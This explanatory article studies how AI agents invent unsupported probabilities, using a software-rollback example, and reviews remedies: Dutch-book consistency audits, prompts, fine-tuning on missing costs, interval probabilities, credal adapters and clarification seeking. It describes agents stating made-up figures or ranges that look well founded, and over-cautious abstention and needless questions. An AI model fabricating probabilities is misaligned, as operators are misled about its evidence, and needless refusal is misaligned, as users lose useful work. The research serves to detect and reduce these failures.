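A Dutch book is a set of bets, like the pair of delivery tickets described earlier, that guarantees a loss to anyone who accepts them at their own stated probabilities. De Finetti's result also holds in reverse, so if the probabilities obey the rules, no such bets exist. The test doesn't require knowing what happened, so it works for decisions whose true odds nobody will ever learn.

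Andrews and Sarkar tested whether 15 models' forecasts of stock returns were consistent. They divided the next day's possible returns into four bands and asked for the probability of each of 14 single bands and combinations in a separate conversation. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave two neighbouring bands probabilities of 0.4000 and 0.3833, which add up to 0.7833, but gave the combined band 0.8167. If these probabilities are used as prices, a bettor can buy a third of a unit on each narrow band and sell a third of a unit on the combined one. The bettor then gains a third of the discrepancy, or about 0.011, whatever the stock's return.

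Their measure of inconsistency is the largest profit that a bettor can guarantee for each unit staked:

max over b of [ min over j of Σᵢ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ) ], with Σᵢ|bᵢ| ≤ 1

Here pᵢ is the stated probability of event i, and bᵢ is the stake on it, negative for a bet against. Mᵢⱼ is 1 if event i happens in outcome j and 0 if it doesn't. The bettor chooses the stakes that make the worst outcome as profitable as possible. The result equals the smallest adjustment that would make the probabilities consistent. In the example, lowering the combined band's probability by 0.011 and raising each narrow band's by the same amount would make them consistent.

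The average guaranteed profit ranged from 0.002 for gpt-oss-120b to 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2. The models' Brier scores differed far less, ranging from 0.197 to 0.216. When the researchers asked gpt-oss-120b about all 14 events at once, the inconsistency almost disappeared, because the model could make its probabilities consistent with one another.

An operator could run a smaller version of the test on the rollback agent. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) uses three kinds of check that suit this agent. The chance that "the alert is genuine" should equal the chance that "the fault is real", if the two statements mean the same thing. A fault that destroys data can't be more likely than a fault of any kind. The chances of a fault and of no fault should add up to 1.

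An agent that fails a consistency check has given at least one wrong figure, but it may have made an arithmetic mistake or rounded carelessly rather than invented the figure. Passing is even weaker evidence, because very different figures can be consistent. An agent could give a 30% chance of a fault and a 70% chance of none, or 90% and 10%, and pass either way. Andrews and Sarkar give the example of a forecaster who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%. The forecast is foolish, but no bettor can guarantee a profit from this person. An invented figure can also satisfy Yamin and colleagues' consistency conditions.

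The test becomes stronger if the bettor can also use the record. Suppose the agent accepts that the present release is a random draw from the 100 earlier ones. It is then committed to a 5% chance of drawing a release that was checked and faulty, and a 40% chance of drawing one that was checked and sound. If the agent states a 90% probability of a fault, the bettor can now make a Dutch book against it, because those commitments allow at most 60%. The bets would expose any figure below 5% or above 60%. They can't distinguish 30% from 45%, because both fit the record. Only the search for a source would show that the agent had no reason to prefer either figure.

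## What reduces the behaviour?

An audit catches an invented probability only after an agent has written it down, and an operator would rather the agent didn't write it at all, or at least didn't decide by it. Researchers have tested several remedies that might help, but on related problems such as missing costs and unclear requests, so any effect on invented probabilities is an inference.

### Telling a model to maximise expected utility

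The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt, such as one telling the model to decide rationally. Bini and colleagues prefaced their 16 psychology questions with an instruction to answer as a rational investor who follows expected utility. Across 12 models released between 2022 and 2024, the share of rational answers rose by 4.3 percentage points on the questions about preferences and by 3.3 points on the questions about beliefs, though the second increase could easily be due to chance.

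On the preference questions, the same sentence increased the share of answers with a confidence score above 0.9 by 6.6 percentage points. The models' confidence therefore rose more than their rationality did. If that also happened when the odds were missing, an operator would get a more confident recommendation based on no more evidence.

Bini and colleagues also tried a longer version that told the model to list the possible outcomes of each action, work out each outcome's utility, weight it by "the probability of the outcome", and add up the results. On three questions about gambles, this did no better than the single sentence. The estimate was about 10 points worse, but it was too imprecise to show that the steps did harm.

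A prompt like this could lead a model to invent probabilities, because it assumes that each outcome has a probability and includes no instructions for when one is missing. In the rollback case, an agent that followed the steps literally would need a figure for the chance of a fault before it could finish. Bini and colleagues didn't check the models' explanations for made-up figures, so we don't know whether this happened.

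Their scoring has a similar bias. They count a model as irrational if it avoids the urn with unknown odds whichever colour wins, but as rational if it invents a 40% share of red balls and so switches urns when the winning colour changes. A prompt could therefore improve this score by making models invent odds. The researchers report the prompt's effect on all six preference questions together, so we can't tell whether any urn answers changed.

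In a separate experiment, researchers asked models for forecasts and investments based on charts, and some models refused to give a figure. The researchers then told them to "always provide a concrete numerical answer". That instruction makes sense in a study that compares forecasts, but a developer who put it in an agent's prompt would remove the refusals that let an operator know when a figure has no support.

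### A prompt that asks what is missing

A better prompt would give the agent something to do when it lacks a probability. The following wording is a proposal, and it is untested:

> Before you recommend an action:
>
> 1. List every quantity the decision depends on and give its source. If you have no source for one, write "missing".
> 2. Work out the threshold, meaning the value of the missing quantity at which the best action changes.
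> 3. Give the range of values the evidence allows, with a reason for each end. If you have no reason for an end, use the most extreme value possible.
> 4. If the same action is best across the whole range, recommend it without asking for anything.
> 5. Otherwise, ask for the missing quantity, or for anything that would show which side of the threshold it is on. If nobody can supply it in time, choose an action, name the rule you used, and say which values would have changed your choice.
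>
> Do not replace a missing quantity with a single number unless you label it as an assumption wherever you use it.

With the original rollback record, an agent that followed these steps might write this constructed answer:

> Rolling back is the better choice if the chance that the fault is real is above 40%. I can't tell whether it is, because nobody checked 55 of the 100 earlier releases. The chance could be anywhere from 5%, if all 55 were sound, to 60%, if all 55 were faulty. Do you know whether more than 35 of the 55 were faulty? If they were, I will roll back, and if not, I will leave the release in place. If you can't find out in time, I will also leave it in place, because the expected loss from leaving it is at most 20 more than from rolling back, while the expected loss from rolling back could be 35 more than from leaving it.

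The operator only has to answer yes or no, because 35 faults among the unchecked releases and 5 among the checked ones add up to exactly 40 in 100. If a rollback cost 70 instead of 40, the agent would stop at the fourth step and recommend leaving the release in place without asking the operator anything.

The second step is harder when two quantities are missing, because there is no longer a single threshold. Suppose again that a real fault does damage only if the on-call engineer misses it. Rolling back is better when the chance of a fault multiplied by the chance of a miss is above 0.4. If the chance of a fault is 60%, rolling back is better only if the engineer would miss more than two thirds of faults. If the chance of a fault is below 40%, no miss rate can justify a rollback. An agent should report the condition on the product, not a separate threshold for each quantity.

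The prompt may help, since models made far fewer unsupported forecasts when Aggarwal told them to judge first whether anyone could know the answer. But a long prompt can do harm. When Bini and colleagues added a summary of known human biases to their one-sentence instruction and told the models to avoid them, the share of rational answers fell by about 29 percentage points. An agent could also go through the prompt's steps and still invent the range in the third.

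### Training models to notice a missing cost

Training may work better than a prompt, and one experiment has trained models to notice that a decision lacks a necessary number. In *Training Language Models To Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, the researchers took decisions with two possible mistakes, acting when there was no need and failing to act when there was. If these mistakes cost F and M, and p is the probability of the event, acting has an expected cost of (1 − p)F and holding back has an expected cost of pM. The two are equal when

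p = F / (F + M)

In one case, the model has to decide whether to offer support to a student who has passed none of nine courses. Unnecessary support costs 100 and a missed dropout costs 1,000, so support is justified if the chance of dropping out is above 100/1,100, or about 9%. In the incomplete version, the researchers replaced the sentence that gave the 100 with a remark that the support takes about 45 minutes to arrange. The model can't work out a threshold from that. If unnecessary support costs 10, the threshold is about 1%, and if it costs 1,000, the threshold is 50%, so a 30% chance of dropping out would justify support at the lower cost but not at the higher one.

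The researchers tested six small open-weight models, with 2 to 12 billion parameters, before and after fine-tuning them on examples of correct responses. Half of the cases were complete, and the rest lacked one cost or both. The correct response to an incomplete case was to give a probability, name any missing costs and take no action. In the table, a response counts as fully correct if it names any missing costs and, when none are missing, chooses the action that fits the model's stated probability.

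| How the model answered | Correctly said what was missing | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, short answer | 11% to 43% | 30% at most |
| Untrained, told to reason or shown a worked example | 87% at most | About 70% for the larger models |
| Trained to give short answers | 85% to 99.7% | 78% to 94% |
| Two trained models in sequence | Same as the row above | 88% to 99% for five of the six models |

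In the first column, the untrained models' short answers scored lower than a program that always answered "nothing is missing", which would have scored about 50%. Training nearly solved this part of the task but helped less with the decision itself. Models trained to give short answers still chose the wrong action in 12% to 27% of complete cases. The researchers therefore trained a second model only on complete cases and sent it only the cases that the first model had judged complete.

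This experiment removed costs but never probabilities. Every response had to include a probability, even when the model took no action. The training examples used the model's own earlier estimates as the correct probabilities, so a model that began with an unsupported 30% would learn to repeat it and act on it consistently. That suits the researchers' aim of making actions agree with stated beliefs, but it could make invented probabilities more stable.

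A similar method might still work for probabilities. A developer could keep both costs and vary the evidence: in some examples engineers would have checked all 100 earlier releases, and in others only 45. The model should call the decision open only if the threshold falls inside the range consistent with the record. Without that condition, the model might learn to stop whenever the record had a gap, much as the accident investigators trained by Bi and colleagues at first left too many solvable cases open.

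The training might not carry over to new kinds of decision, though. In a related test with complete information, the researchers left whole groups of payoff descriptions, such as those about bets and trades, out of the training. When tested on the omitted groups, the models trained to give short answers still contradicted their own stated probabilities in 16% to 43% of decisions. They did much better on new subjects.

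### Asking for a range

Agents might invent fewer single figures if developers let them give a range. Yang, Muandet and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizing LLM’s Higher-order Uncertainty via Imprecise Probabilities*, asked models to give each possible answer to a question a lower probability, the smallest plausible value, and an upper probability, the largest defensible value.

The researchers checked that the lower probabilities added up to no more than 1, and asked the model again if they didn't. If a model gives "yes" at least 0.6 and "no" at least 0.5, no probability distribution can satisfy both. Subtracting the total from 1 measures how much probability the model leaves unassigned. In the rollback record, the chance of a fault is at least 0.05 and the chance of no fault is at least 0.4, so the measure is 1 − 0.45 = 0.55, which is also the share of releases that nobody checked.

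In one experiment, GPT-5-mini saw pairs of letter strings, such as APPLE and BQQMF, and had to infer the rule and apply it to a new string. As it saw more pairs, it made fewer mistakes, and a range-based measure of its uncertainty also fell. When the researchers asked for a single confidence score instead, the model's stated uncertainty stayed high. They also made some letters lower-case at random, which the model couldn't learn to predict from more examples. The range-based measure barely changed, so it seems to track missing knowledge rather than randomness in the task.

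The results on ordinary questions were mixed. Yang and colleagues measured how often a wrong answer received a higher uncertainty score than a right one. On three sets of unambiguous questions, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 4 to 5 points higher with ranges than with a single confidence score. For GPT-5, the difference was between −0.4 and 1.3 points, too small to matter much. Asking for ranges took about the same resources as asking for a single score.

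Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify whether the stated ranges are rational. Their questions also had right answers but no payoffs, so the results don't show whether ranges lead to better decisions.

A model can also invent a range, because the prompt asks what it finds plausible and defensible but doesn't ask for the basis of each end. In the rollback case, an agent might say that the chance of a fault is between 10% and 35%, which puts the chance of no fault between 65% and 90%. The lower probabilities add up to 75%, so the answer passes the check. The whole range is also below the 40% threshold, so the decision to leave the release in place looks settled, although a 60% chance of a fault is consistent with the record. This range could mislead an operator more than an invented 30% would, because the agent appears to have allowed for what it doesn't know.

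### Committing only when one answer dominates

Developers can also obtain a range without asking the model for one. In *Credal Large Language Models for Semantic Commitment under Uncertainty*, Manchingal, Nikolenko and Cuzzolin (2026) trained five adapters for each of three models. An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model answers without changing its original weights. They trained each model's five adapters with different settings and on different random samples of the same data, so the adapters sometimes disagreed. The lowest and highest probabilities the adapters give an answer are the lower and upper bounds of its range.

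Most systems of this kind average the adapters' probabilities, which hides their disagreement. Manchingal and colleagues kept the bounds and applied a rule called interval dominance. The system gives a single answer only if that answer's lower bound is above every other answer's upper bound. Otherwise, it returns every answer the rule can't exclude.

Suppose a nightly job has failed, and three adapters give these probabilities for the cause:

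| Cause | Adapter 1 | Adapter 2 | Adapter 3 | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network | 60% | 55% | 70% | 55% | 70% |
| Disk | 25% | 30% | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| Code | 15% | 15% | 10% | 10% | 15% |

The system commits to the network because the network's lower bound, 55%, is above the upper bounds of 30% for the disk and 15% for the code. Suppose the second adapter instead gives the network 40%, the disk 45% and the code 15%. The network's lower bound falls to 40%, below the disk's new upper bound of 45%, so the system doesn't commit. It can still exclude the code, whose upper bound is 15%, so it returns "network or disk".

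The rule is very cautious. Suppose the first adapter gives the three causes 50%, 45% and 5%, the second gives them 40%, 25% and 35%, and the third stays as it is in the table. All three adapters now give the network the highest probability. But the network's lower bound (40%, from the second adapter) is below the disk's upper bound (45%, from the first), so the system again returns "network or disk". The separate bounds don't show that every adapter gives the network a higher probability than the disk. Walley's rule would choose the network, because it compares two options under one probability model at a time.

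Manchingal and colleagues tested the method on three models from 2024: Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. On multiple-choice questions, the models committed to an answer 73% to 91% of the time, and 89% to 98% of those answers were right. On open-ended questions about a passage, they committed to an answer 31% to 48% of the time. When the researchers swapped the passage for an unrelated one, that rate fell to 4% to 8%.

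Much of that drop seems to come from having several adapters. The researchers also averaged the five adapters' probabilities and set a cut-off so that, with the right passage, the averaged system answered as often as interval dominance did. With the wrong passage, the averaged system answered at most 8% of the questions, though on Gemma it answered more than twice as often as interval dominance. The main practical advantage of interval dominance is that nobody has to choose a cut-off.

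Adapters can also agree on a probability that the evidence doesn't support. All five share one underlying model, and Manchingal and colleagues note that they can share its errors. In the rollback case, every adapter might put the chance of a fault at 30% because similar alerts appeared with that figure in the training text. The lower and upper bounds would then both be 30%, which would make the invented probability look certain. The operator needs a credal set of every probability model consistent with the record, but this set contains only the estimates of five similar models.

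The rule also has to take account of payoffs. The researchers give a version for a system that gains 1 point for a right answer, loses k points for a wrong one and scores 0 for declining. If L is the lower bound of the best answer, its worst expected score is L − (1 − L)k, so the system should answer only if

L ≥ k / (1 + k)

If a mistake lost 1 point, the threshold would be 50%, so with a lower bound of 55% the system would commit to the network. If a mistake lost 8 points, the threshold would be about 89%, and the system would decline.

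An operator could apply interval dominance directly to actions, so that the agent commits to an action only if its highest expected loss is below the lowest expected loss of every alternative. In the original rollback case, leaving the release in place has an expected loss of 5 to 60 and a rollback has one of 40. Neither action meets the condition, so the agent wouldn't commit. If a rollback had an expected loss of 70, leaving the release in place would meet it. This version uses the range from the record and needs no adapters.

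### Separating an unclear request from a difficult action

An agent can ask a question instead of committing, but it first has to recognise that a question would help. If a shopping agent reports 40% confidence, it may have too many similar shirts to choose from, or the customer may not have mentioned a colour. Only the second problem is a reason to ask the customer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore had agents report two numbers at each step.

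One number was the agent's confidence that its next action would make progress. The other was its rating of how incomplete the request was, from 0 (only one possible reading) to 1 (critical details missing). The agent gave the second number before choosing an action, and the prompt included an instruction to ask for clarification if that number was 0.5 or higher.

Matsnev tested five models on simulated shopping and household tasks, with details missing from half of them. A request for a black leather item might omit the colour and material, and a household agent might be told to "put a mug somewhere". If the agent asked about an incomplete task, it received the full request and carried on.

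| Model | Household: share of its questions that were needless | Household: incomplete tasks where it never asked | Shopping: share of its questions that were needless | Shopping: incomplete tasks where it never asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 6.2% | 51.6% | 73.3% | 89.5% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 40.9% | 7.1% | 45.3% | 30.0% |
| GLM-4.7 | 26.3% | 39.1% | 30.6% | 17.1% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 43.9% | 25.8% | 50.0% | 48.9% |
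| GPT-OSS-120B | 28.6% | 27.1% | 75.5% | 74.5% |

Matsnev combines these two kinds of error into an F1 score, which is 1 for an agent that asks exactly when it should. On the household tasks, the new method's average score was 73% higher than that of agents that reported a single confidence score. But this comparison makes the method look better than it is. An agent that asked about every task would score 0.67, because it would find all the incomplete tasks and half of its questions would be justified. The new method averaged 0.68 on the household tasks and 0.46 on the shopping tasks.

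On the household tasks, the models correctly distinguished complete from incomplete tasks 62% to 76% of the time, which is still better than the 50% an agent would get by always asking. On the shopping tasks, only DeepSeek and GLM-4.7 did better than 50%.

Changing the cut-off didn't help every model. When Matsnev raised it from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek asked far fewer needless questions and still caught nearly all the incomplete tasks. GPT-5.1 almost stopped asking questions and missed 96% of the incomplete tasks.

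The extra reporting may also take effort away from the task. The average success rate over all models and benchmarks was 28.6% with a single confidence score and 27.0% with the two numbers. That difference could be chance, but Matsnev read some of the failures and found that the agents had often spent much of their reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on what to do.

The two numbers would not reveal the gap in the rollback case. The operator's question is clear, so an agent could correctly rate the request as complete and then report 60% confidence in leaving the release in place, with no sign that the fault rate is missing. To catch this, the agent would need to report separately whether the evidence determines the probabilities that the decision depends on. It may not judge this reliably, since several of these models had trouble noticing that a customer hadn't named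 a colour.

### What caution costs

Each of these remedies can make an agent too cautious to be useful. Suppose a system's best guess would be right on 65 of 100 questions, but it answers only 40 of them and gets 38 right. It avoids 33 wrong answers but also withholds 27 right ones. That might be a good trade for medical questions, but a person searching for a restaurant would probably prefer the guesses.

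Needless questions also have a downside, and whether to accept them depends on how much could be lost when the agent fails to ask a needed one. Suppose an agent faces 1,000 rollback decisions, 100 of them open like the original one and 900 settled. Under one prompt, it asks about all 100 open decisions and 270 of the settled ones. Under another, it asks about 50 open decisions and no settled ones, and it leaves the release in place in the other 50 open decisions. In each of those 50, the expected loss is up to 20 higher than with the better choice, for a total of up to 1,000.

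Suppose every question gets a useful answer but carries a penalty of 2 units. The first prompt's 370 questions then total 740 units. The second prompt's 50 questions total 100, and the questions it failed to ask add at most 1,000, so its total could reach 1,100 and the first prompt is safer. If the penalty is 5 units per question, the first prompt totals 1,850 and the second at most 1,250, so the second is better. Many benchmarks count needless and missed questions equally, so an operator can't use them to choose between the prompts.

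A range that reflects the agent's real uncertainty can also be too wide to show which action to take, as in the original rollback case. Making up a narrower range would only hide the problem, but the agent can work out how much new evidence would settle the decision.

If engineers found 21 more of the old releases sound, at most 39 of the 100 could be faulty, and the agent should leave the new release in place. If they found 36 more faulty, at least 41 of the 100 would be, and it should roll back. The agent could therefore ask the engineers to keep checking until they reached one of these results. Whether that is worth the engineers' time depends on how long each check takes and how soon a fault could do damage.
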